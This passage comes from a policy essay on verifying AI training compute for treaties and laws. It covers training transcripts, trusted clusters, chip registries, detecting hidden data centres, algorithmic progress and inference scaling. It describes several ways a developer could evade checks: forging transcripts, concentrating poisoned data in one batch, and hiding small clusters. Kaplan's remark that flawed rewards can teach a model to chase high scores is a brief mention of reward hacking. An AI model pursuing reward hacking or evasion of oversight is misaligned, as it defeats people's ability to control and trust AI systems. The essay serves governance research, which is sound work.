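A matching hash proves that the owner has the shard, but not that the shard came from the data in the transcript. The Verifier could repeat the whole run to find out, but this would take as much compute as the original run and require the owner to hand over everything it wants to keep secret.

Shavit's way around both problems is a trusted cluster, a modest set of AI chips with no connection to the outside world. Baker and colleagues describe how two parties who distrust each other might share one. The Verifier supplies the chips and guards them, so that it can believe the results. The Prover controls what leaves the building, including signals and storage devices, so that it can be confident that little more than a verdict gets out. A check then goes like this:

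1. The Verifier chooses some segments of the transcript and gives the cluster the hashes that it already holds.
2. The Prover loads the actual settings, data and checkpoints, and the cluster confirms that they match the hashes.
3. The cluster starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training steps up to the next, and measures the distance between its own result and the recorded weights. The distance must be smaller than a set tolerance. Where the segment leads to a chip's snapshot, the corresponding shard must match too.
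4. The cluster runs whatever tests the rule calls for.
5. The cluster reports a pass or a fail.

The owner has to store the checkpoints until then, and each may take up terabytes. Shavit expects the total overhead of verification to grow in proportion to the compute the owner uses, and thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than 20 per cent.

### Faking a transcript

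The idea of repeating segments comes from proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to settle who had trained a model. The claimant produces a training record. The judge checks that the starting weights look random, picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them. A thief who has only the final weights and the unordered data should find it hard to invent a record that passes, but other researchers have found ways to do it.

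A regulator faces a better-equipped forger than a judge does, because the developer really did train the model and has a genuine transcript to alter, perhaps by leaving out the exploit code. The developer may also be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the original run. Shavit calls what the regulator needs a proof-of-training-transcript. The method must accept a true transcript with high probability, using no more than a set amount of the regulator's computing time, J. Anyone who uses less than some amount of computing time, F, must have at most a small probability of passing with a transcript whose data or hyperparameters differ substantially from the true ones. J should be small and F very large. Shavit had no method that was proven secure and left the problem to others.

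He does suggest some ways to make forgery harder. A Prover could report a long run as several short ones, each starting from the last one's final weights, so that none exceeds the threshold. A rule could prevent this by requiring every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed, so that the Verifier can regenerate them. Fine-tuning starts from a finished model, so it would presumably have to count as part of the earlier run. The Prover could also be required to log a hash of its data and settings before training, when it doesn't yet know what the snapshots will contain and so can't prepare a false history that leads to them. The Verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a Prover who must submit its transcript first can't be sure of passing them.

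*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), which Shavit wrote with Dami Choi and David Duvenaud, adds a test for invented checkpoints. A model briefly does better on data it has just seen than on similar data it hasn't seen. If the transcript places a checkpoint straight after a particular batch, the Verifier can look for this improvement without retraining anything. In tests on the Pythia family of models, 10 per cent of the training data was enough to show the pattern.

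The test is much weaker at detecting data added to the declared set. A model trained on all the declared data plus something secret shows the same bumps as a model trained on the declared data alone. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that the test could not reliably detect added data in their experiments. This makes it less useful to a regulator worried about exploit code, who is mostly concerned with additions.

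### Arithmetic that doesn't repeat

Step 3 needs a tolerance because two honest repetitions of the same training can give different weights. Computers round almost every result, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In the common 16-bit format, adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,504 after rounding, so adding 65,504 then gives 0. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different chip models add them in different orders. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which multiplying two four-number lists produces 0 on one NVIDIA chip and 0.002 on another. Over a long run, such differences accumulate. They also make cheating harder to detect, because a deliberate change that stays within the tolerance looks like rounding.

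Hawkeye shows how an inspector could reproduce an NVIDIA chip's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. Badash and colleagues fed chosen numbers to the chips' matrix-multiplication units to work out the order in which they add and where they round, then wrote a program that does the same. Its results matched the chips' to the last bit in every test, across three chip designs and three number formats. The developer doesn't have to change how it trains and only has to say which chip it used. But matrix multiplication is only part of a training step, and a check would also have to match the order in which separate chips combine their results. Ordinary processors are also slow at this work. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that emulating AI chips costs around 10,000 times as much as using them, which suggests that a method like this is best for small spot checks.

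Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, instead made the training itself exactly reproducible. Their company, Gensyn, wrote software that performs every sum in a fixed order, derives each random number from a seed and a position, and feeds in the data in the same sequence regardless of the number of chips. They used it to train a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens, which took about a month on 48 H100s. They published the data, a hash for each step and a full checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can now replay a step on a single consumer graphics card or an Apple computer, and the result should match exactly, so the check needs no margin of error that a forger could exploit.

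Gensyn paid for this in speed. On the same 48 chips, ordinary optimised software ran about five times as fast, or nearly seven times as fast once one counts the time that Gensyn's system spent on hashing. At a factor of five, the example model would need 175,000 H100-days instead of 35,000. This is a long way from the 1 per cent that Shavit hoped for, though Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all the cost of hashing. By the usual formula, their run took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a three-hundredth of the compute for the example model, so it's also unclear how the overhead would change on thousands of chips. (It shrank somewhat between 8 chips and 48.)

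### Cheaper certificates

Liu and Sharma greatly reduce the overhead by having the trainer's own computer produce the evidence during training. For each update, their software records a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after. It signs these records into a chain, so altering one link breaks the rest. It also picks 1 per cent of the updates at random and repeats them immediately. With models of up to 2 billion parameters, this slowed training by at most 19 per cent.

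If a cheat tampers with k updates, repeating 1 per cent of all updates has a 1 − 0.99ᵏ chance of including at least one of them. That chance is 92 per cent for 250 tampered updates and 1 per cent for a single one. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of attacks large enough to matter, but they spread their attacks evenly over the run. Someone who put all 250 of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents into one batch would probably avoid detection, although concentrating them might also reduce their effect on the model.

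The larger weakness for a treaty is that the fast version relies on a scrambled program running on the trainer's machine, which Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't take apart or imitate. That seems reasonable for researchers checking one another's papers, which is what they built the system for, but it isn't a safe assumption about an intelligence service. Their largest tests also used only two chips.

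A zero-knowledge proof would let a Verifier check a training run without a trusted cluster. This cryptographic method proves that a computation followed certain rules without revealing its inputs. Shavit ruled it out in 2023 for long training runs on models with billions of parameters, because producing the proofs took far too much computing. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes existing systems that can prove each step of a training run and combine the proofs into one certificate. They work best for a kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on while the large base model stays fixed. Other systems use less computing to prove narrower claims, such as that a checkpoint gets the score its developer claims on inputs an auditor chose. The computing needed for that proof doesn't depend on how long the training took.

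Zero-knowledge proofs are hard to scale to large training runs. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs a little under a second to prove one update of a model with 10 million parameters. The example model has 10,000 times as many. Even if proving time grew only in proportion to model size, one update could take more than two hours, and a run has many thousands of updates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that zero-knowledge verification can still work for the most advanced training, but for now the designs meant for early use treat it as a fallback.

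### Reinforcement learning

A developer can fix the order of its pretraining data in advance and log a hash of it, but it can't do this for online reinforcement learning, because the model generates most of the training data during the run. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend his precommitment idea to this case. The gap has become more serious since 2023, as developers have moved more of their compute into post-training.

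The Verifier could treat the saved attempts and their scores as ordinary training data and repeat the updates that followed. That would show that the developer trained on those attempts, but not that the declared model wrote them. A developer could slip in material from elsewhere, such as worked examples of cyberattacks. To rule this out, the Verifier would have to repeat some of the inference too. Rounding is a particular problem for this step because a difference in the last digit can occasionally make the model choose another word, and the rest of the attempt may then change.

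### Older chips

Shavit's snapshots are only as trustworthy as the firmware that takes them. The chip has to refuse any firmware its maker hasn't signed, block a return to earlier versions that don't log, and keep its signing key secret. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use in 2023, many without these features, and Shavit says it may be impossible to upgrade them or even to find them all. He expects them to matter less as newer chips get faster. Until then, the system can only be relied on to detect runs too large to train on the old chips.

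Baker and colleagues doubt that new chips are good enough either. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop helped break an Intel security module with a high official certification, and chip companies tend to put speed ahead of security. Hardware flaws often can't be fixed after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Their alternative is to leave the AI chips unmodified and attach separate devices that both sides have examined. One such device is a network tap, which records a sample of the data passing between chips or servers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway of this kind, though so far only as a schematic design. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, describes a complete procedure that uses taps. The taps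 capture the evidence, the owner commits to its records, and an isolated cluster later repeats a random sample of the work. This procedure keeps most of Shavit's logic but doesn't need his firmware.

The fastest links between AI chips are proprietary and sometimes share a package with the chip, so tapping all the traffic would require redesigning hardware. A tap farther from the chips captures less traffic, and what it captures is useless if it is encrypted and the owner keeps the key.

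### The chip registry

Every calculation so far depends on C, the number of chips the owner has. If a company owns 100,000 chips but declares only 90,000, the inspectors will never sample the other 10,000, which are more than enough for the run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Shavit would therefore have an international consortium of governments keep a directory of chip owners. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips there, with cameras on the key machines. Each holder would then be responsible for the chips until the next one received them, through cutting and packaging to the final buyer. The directory would list the buyer's name beside the chip's permanent ID, and owners would report resales and breakages. The random inspections would also test the directory, because an owner who has secretly sold a chip can't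 show it to inspectors. If a large number of chips disappeared in a supposed accident, the consortium would investigate.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider a registry workable for new chips, because so few firms can make them or the memory and packaging they need. A registry that started today would need another way to find chips that have already been sold. Of the 20.2 million in the estimate Koopmanschap and Barten use, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to a particular company. Another 1.1 million were in China, and about 3.4 million belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run in Shavit's example would need less than 0.3 per cent of those 3.4 million chips for a month.

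### Runs that nobody declared

Most of the recent technical work helps an honest developer prove what it did. This is useful, but a dishonest developer can submit perfect records of its lawful runs and leave out the forbidden one. The Verifier has two tasks, checking declared jobs and ruling out undeclared ones, and Baker and colleagues split each into two subgoals. The table lists these subgoals next to the parts of Shavit's design.

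| What the Verifier has to establish | How Shavit would do it | Other methods in Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The declared computing jobs happened as described | Transcripts, partly repeated on a trusted cluster | Certificates that the chips sign; network taps |
| The declared jobs comply with the rule | Tests on the trusted cluster | Tests inside secure chips |
| Known data centres did no other large jobs | Snapshots and random inspections | Network taps; sensors that measure power use |
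| There are no undeclared large clusters | Chip registry | Chips or servers that refuse forbidden work |

A Prover who wants to cheat will choose whichever of these the Verifier checks worst. If inspectors would detect a false transcript 99 per cent of the time but a hidden cluster only 10 per cent of the time, a sensible Prover will hide a cluster, and the chance of catching it will stay at about 10 per cent even if transcripts improve.

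A newer paper, *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, deals with undeclared jobs directly. It proposes a way for a data centre to show that it is not training a frontier model without revealing what it is doing instead. The method depends on compartmentalization, a property that inference is supposed to have naturally and that frontier training can't have. If that holds up, an owner could show that much of its ordinary work isn't frontier training without supplying a transcript for it. The method would not cover a data centre that the Verifier doesn't know exists.

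Because each method has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues recommend several at once. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four subgoals:

- security features inside the AI chips
- network taps
- sensors outside the chips, together with the partial repetition of jobs
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

They think skilled cheats could probably get around the three technical layers until much more research is done. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, is more optimistic. It finds that, even under pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many possible agreements without speculative technology, and some with existing hardware. The two assessments are compatible, since a modest agreement is easier to verify than a broad one, but neither supports relying on transcripts alone.

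The three layers that depend on people need no new hardware and could start soonest. They work because a large project has many potential informants. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to its Gemini models. A state could still restrict a forbidden run to a small, loyal and closely watched team. Baker and colleagues also warn that as AI takes over more of the engineering, a developer will need fewer people who might inform on it.

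## How small a run can be found, and how much a small run can do

In Shavit's proposal, inspectors sample from a list of known chips. If a developer trains on unlisted chips, someone has to find the building that houses them first, and small buildings are harder to find than large ones. Below some size, a run can go unnoticed however good the inspections of listed chips are.

Even with better detection, a threshold on training compute protects people only if models trained below it can't do much harm. Better algorithms and longer inference both increase the harm those models can do.

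### What gives a data centre away

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three jobs: keeping monitored chips within the rules, steering newly made chips into monitored facilities, and finding undeclared facilities. In their analysis, as a violation takes fewer chips, monitoring known chips gets more expensive but remains feasible, because inspectors deal with each chip separately. Steering new chips works as long as only a few firms can make them. But finding undeclared facilities becomes much harder below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (computing power equal to that of 10,000 H100s), which draw about 10 megawatts. Larger facilities are mostly detectable if nobody is deliberately hiding them.

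Most of the evidence for this figure concerns cooling. Chips turn nearly all the power they draw into heat, and at 10 megawatts operators remove it with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The building can be small, at roughly 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd in a satellite image. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents more often has air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 H100-equivalents, ordinary commercial air conditioning is enough.

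Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the available sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. The largest of those four was 3.2 megawatts, so the test doesn't show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts the program starts to fail. The result also leaves out false alarms, which matter in a search of a whole country because inspectors would have to check every warehouse the program mistook for a data centre.

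Electricity records can also help identify a data centre, because it draws power steadily day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that is probably too low, but a list of that length is still short enough to check. It would also have to include other steady users, such as the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified in the country. A 0.1-megawatt data centre would have to be picked out from millions of mid-size commercial customers. Unlike satellite imaging, which requires no permission, this method also depends on the electricity company's cooperation.

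Sales records and company documents can reveal who owns the chips, but not necessarily where they are. Epoch AI traced more than three-quarters of the world's AI chips to an owner, but the data centres it has located hold only 15 per cent of them, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million with no known owner. They use this number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The bound is very loose, since a million H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in three days.

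Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on one analysis of public data. That analysis shows that facilities of that size can be found, but not that smaller ones would escape discovery, since intelligence agencies may have better methods. But Koopmanschap and Barten also can't rule out that a government making a serious effort could hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

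### What a facility of each size could train

The table assumes 40 per cent utilisation, as in the earlier examples.

| Facility, in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Compute in 100 days | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP | almost 10 months |

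Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass that limit in three days, and one with 1,000 would pass it in a month, so searching for buildings would not be enough to enforce the treaty. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would be much easier to enforce this way, because 10,000 H100-equivalents would need almost ten months to reach it.

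Satellites and electricity meters, however, detect power use, while the rules set their thresholds in FLOP. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the amount of training a 10-megawatt building can do keeps growing. Koopmanschap and Barten list better hardware among the trends that will make any given threshold harder to enforce.

Spreading training over many small sites also weakens any system that registers clusters by size, because no single site has to be large. The proposed remedies are to track individual chips, as in Shavit's registry, which works at any cluster size, and to run whistleblower programmes that expose undeclared sites. But tracking doesn't help with chips whose holders are already unknown, and a small site has fewer employees who might report the site. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, so their conclusions cover only specialised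 AI chips.

### What three years do to a fixed threshold

Better algorithms also shrink the run that a given ability requires. If they cut the necessary compute by a factor of g each year, then

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ gᵗ

The same formula shows what happens to a fixed threshold. A developer who stays just under it gets, after t years, a model that would take gᵗ times as much compute to train today. Here is the effect of three years on a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP:

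| Yearly factor | Compute then needed for what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today | In H100-days | Today's equivalent of a 10²⁴ FLOP run in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 1,080 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 135 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 16 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 7 | 4.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a job for 1,000 H100s would need only 37 three years later, running for the same time. At a factor of 6, it would need five. To keep the same abilities out of reach, the regulator would have to lower the threshold to the figure in the second column and find much smaller runs. Each tenfold fall in compute moves a run down one row in the table of facilities, which takes 25 months at a factor of 3 and 15 months at a factor of 6.

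Barnett collected estimates of this factor ranging from 3 to 60. A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's ability falls, which it calls catch-up progress. The weighted mean is nearly 60 a year but the median is only 16, so a few very steep declines account for much of the mean.

Missing data may also make these figures too high. The analysis leaves out closed models whose training compute outsiders cannot estimate well. For example, it treats xAI's Grok 3 as the first model at its level, although OpenAI's o1 reached that level earlier and may have used less compute. If it did, the decline started from a lower point and was less steep.

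Another reason not to apply a factor measured on the largest runs to small ones is that many improvements do little at small scale and more as training compute grows, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In Davidson's invented example, a new design saves about 10 per cent of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Someone with a few dozen chips would then benefit much less from new methods than a leading company would. This is less of a problem for catch-up estimates, which compare real models, including later ones trained with less compute, and so already reflect whatever the methods lose at smaller scale.

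Progress may also be speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not be surprised by a factor anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the doubling applied fully to training efficiency, the yearly improvement would rise from a factor of 3 to a factor of 9, and three years would cut the necessary compute by a factor of 729 instead of 27.

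That is a generous assumption, because METR's estimate covers AI progress at the company generally. The estimate is also hard for outsiders to check, because METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A separate METR analysis examined OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a freshly pretrained model predicts text. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, METR found that this loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, but that a broad index of ability had not sped up as much.

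### Leading models below 10²⁶ FLOP

McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is the threshold in California's and New York's laws on frontier AI. Some of these models were ahead of every earlier model, and many took much less compute than the threshold. The total includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread.

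According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms, so total training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and without slowing its research.

Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need a great deal of it for experiments, generating data and reinforcement learning. The compute total for one finished model excludes the failed experiments from which the developer learned how to train it. A newcomer would need far more than that total if they had to repeat the research, but not if they had learned the method from a colleague or a publication. So the disclosure is more worrying for a regulator if the methods spread.

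In the LessWrong thread, backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for most treaty proposals that depend on verifying compute. One of these, Plan A, would have developers publish their algorithmic advances, on the assumption that inspectors would already be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If fewer chips are enough, that assumption stops being true sooner. Another commenter adds that secret projects would then be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

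Vladimir Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take. A claim about "most" of the year's models still allows the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods discovered since are three times as efficient. If so, matching Fable 5 would still take 10²⁶ FLOP.

In 100 days, a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents can do 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third of Nesov's figure. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, the run would fit there within about a year. At a factor of 6, it would fit within about seven months. A developer could then match Fable 5 in a building close to the smallest that satellites can reliably detect.

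### Spending more compute when the model runs

The discussion so far has assumed that a given training run produces a model of fixed ability, but ability also depends on how much inference the model uses. By Ord's rule of thumb, cited in the discussion of upstream regulation, ten times as much inference has about the same effect as five times as much pretraining. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a range of 3 to 10 times as much pretraining.

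Ord makes two arguments about how this affects training rules, one about deployment and one about training itself. The deployment argument, which follows from the rule of thumb, is that with enough inference, a model trained below the threshold can perform like one trained above it. The extra compute is also harder to locate, because inference doesn't need the large central data centres that pretraining does.

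If each task takes 100 times as much inference, though, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model at once, which slows deployment. Ord thinks the first AI systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers, which would give governments some time to study the systems before they affected the whole economy.

The expense matters less to someone who wants only a few excellent answers, such as how to obtain chemical or biological weapons, so Ord expects more models to become able to supply them. Extra inference helps most with problems whose answers can be checked and with tasks that take people a long time.

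### Can inference replace training?

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tests Ord's arguments against public benchmark results. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the study on a fellowship at MIRI, with Barnett as mentor, and MIRI's draft treaty depends on training compute thresholds. The study covers four benchmarks in mathematics, science, general expert knowledge and reasoning over long documents. For each, Ruiloba Portilla grouped the published test runs by how many tokens the model produced and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

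For models from every half-year that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores rose with the number of tokens at first and then levelled off. Models with more training compute scored higher at any number of tokens, so the best results required both a large training run and a lot of inference. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds are still useful, and that Ord's example of a 10²⁴ FLOP model performing like one of about 10²⁷ FLOP now looks somewhat less likely.

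To estimate the exchange rate, Ruiloba Portilla looked at how many tokens a model needs to score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, although the post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25.

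A smaller model also uses less compute for each token, so the increase in inference compute is smaller than the increase in tokens. Under the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. A model trained with a tenth of the compute then has about a third as many parameters, and producing 14 times as many tokens takes about 4.5 times as much compute. The 4.5 is an illustration, because real models often depart from that rule and the comparison comes from a single score on one benchmark. Still, making up for a tenfold cut in training compute may take much less extra inference compute than the post suggests.

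The absolute amount of compute is still tiny. The example model could produce the 1.6 million tokens for the whole benchmark with 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 13 minutes of one H100's arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation. A company with millions of users would notice a 14- or 25-fold increase in compute, but someone with one problem to solve would not.

The levelling-off could stop that person, if no amount of inference makes up for a small training run. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the curves. A benchmark score can't exceed 100 per cent, so some flattening would occur even if the models kept improving. The number of tokens at which scores peak has also generally grown over time. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the analysis doesn't cover repeated sampling, in which a model makes many attempts and someone keeps the best one. This is an obvious strategy for any task whose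 result is easy to check.

Most companies also don't disclose the training compute of their closed models, so those figures are estimates with wide margins of error. Too few public results exist to compare models by training compute, tokens and release date at once. A newer model may do well with little training compute because its developer had better algorithms, and this would look like a benefit of inference or hide one.

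Comparing two of OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, avoids that problem. OpenAI released them on the same day, and the larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. With the same number of tokens, the larger model scored higher on every benchmark, but how much each model gained from extra tokens depended heavily on the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more.

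Ruiloba Portilla notes that the larger model tended to gain more on the harder benchmarks, though with exceptions. This pattern supports the use of training thresholds if the dangerous tasks are also hard, because a small model would then gain less from long reasoning on those tasks. However, the gains are calculated from only two settings for each model, low and high reasoning effort. Comparing scores at equal numbers of tokens also doesn't show whether the smaller model could catch up by using many more.

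### Using inference to make training data

Ord's argument about training concerns a developer who uses inference to improve the next model. The developer has a model work at length on many problems, keeps the good solutions, and trains a new model of similar size to produce such solutions more directly. The new model can then work at length on harder problems, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, learned in a similar way from its own games.

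If the cycle works well, the model improves each time without growing. The amount of compute counted toward a threshold depends on which steps the rule includes. Suppose the example model writes 1 trillion tokens of solutions, a grading program keeps the best tenth, and the developer trains a new model of the same size on those 100 billion tokens. Writing the solutions takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP and training on them takes 6 × 10²². A rule that counted only the training step would miss more than three-quarters of the total compute. An inspector who saw the model writing solutions might also think it was serving customers.

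It is unclear how well the cycle works in practice. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI used many runs of o1 to generate training data for its successor, o3. But xAI reportedly used about 10²⁶ FLOP to post-train Grok 4, roughly as much as to pretrain it, and the results don't seem to have improved much. Ord attributes this to the inefficiency of reinforcement learning on large models.

Figures on pretraining loss give a better idea of how much developers gain after pretraining. As Kaplan points out, this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so if pretraining alone determined ability, models with equal loss should be about equally able. 机器之心 reports the relevant numbers for several OpenAI models, together with their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

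| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score on the ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 is more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

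These comparisons don't separate Ord's two arguments, because o1 and o3 also reason at length when they answer. But they are still evidence against any limit that covers only pretraining. Kaplan expects such a limit to push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this potentially more dangerous, because a mistake in the rewards can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what people want. A limit on total compute gives developers less scope to make this shift, provided it includes the compute used to generate the practice attempts.

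Ruiloba Portilla finds the conditions for Ord's cycle in place but can't tell from public data whether anyone is running it. Models are getting smaller for a given amount of training compute, by about half every 15 months relative to the size that would make best use of the training budget. Developers accept less efficient training in exchange for cheaper inference, which also makes it cheaper to generate training data. The cost of running a fixed collection of benchmarks at a given level of ability has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year. (That number is very uncertain. A weighted average gives 32,000, or 27 without the one level of ability where OpenAI's expensive o1 distorts the trend.)

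### The case that thresholds are already failing

*The Inference Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, draws a harsher conclusion from the same developments. It argues that rules based on training have three weaknesses once the same weights can perform very differently depending on how much inference they get. Developers can train below a threshold and use inference to reach the level of leading models, without attracting the extra scrutiny meant for such models. Safety tests with a fixed amount of inference can miss abilities that appear when a model reasons for longer. Auditors may be unable to follow how a model reached its answer, because developers can hide its reasoning and visible reasoning doesn't always reflect what the model did.

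Ruiloba Portilla's results weaken the claim about thresholds, since they suggest that inference can make up for only part of the difference in training. They don't solve the problem with safety tests, because even if every model's performance eventually levels off, a tester who stops too early will underestimate the model, as AISI's simulated network attack showed. *The Inference Gap* recommends that testers take the inference budget into account, and that operators log a model's reasoning in regulated uses. Operators would have to keep logging for as long as people use the model, so a Verifier who watches only training can't enforce the logging rule.

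Ruiloba Portilla also thinks that regulators should allow for inference when they choose a threshold, and the allowance could be large. Suppose a regulator wants to prevent access to abilities that currently take 10²⁴ FLOP of training, and expects some users to use 100 times the usual amount of inference. At Ord's rate, each tenfold increase in inference is equivalent to a fivefold increase in training, so those users would get the equivalent of 25 times as much training. The regulator would therefore have to set the limit at 4 × 10²² FLOP. Twelve H100s could exceed that in 100 days, and a cluster that small can't be found by looking for cooling towers.

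## How laws and treaty proposals use training compute

The European and American laws that mention training compute use it to decide which developers must follow certain rules, such as testing their models or reporting accidents. They don't limit how much compute a developer may use. Treaty proposals mostly use training compute to define which training runs would be banned.

A training-compute threshold can define what a rule prohibits, or only which developers the rule applies to. With reliable training records, a Verifier can completely enforce a ban on training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If the rule instead requires developers who exceed that threshold to report serious accidents, the Verifier can use the same records to identify those developers, but not to find out whether an accident happened or whether a developer failed to report it.

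*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using compute only as a trigger. Compute is a rough guide to risk, but a developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies. The United States was the first government to use a compute threshold, in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked.

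### Four laws with a trigger

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *GPAI models*, a compliance guide. Providers of such models have had extra duties since August 2025.

Three American states set their training-compute thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York amended its act in March 2026 to align it with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois act as largely modelled on the other two.

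The example model, at 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, falls below all four triggers. Llama 3.1, at about 4 × 10²⁵, exceeds the European trigger but not the American ones. All four laws count a developer's later training as well as pretraining.

In the three states, most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or started training a model above the threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Determining whether a company is covered therefore requires its accounts as well as its training records.

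The table lists the main duties, drawing on Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (*Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*) and three state texts: AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois text is the engrossed bill, which predates final passage.

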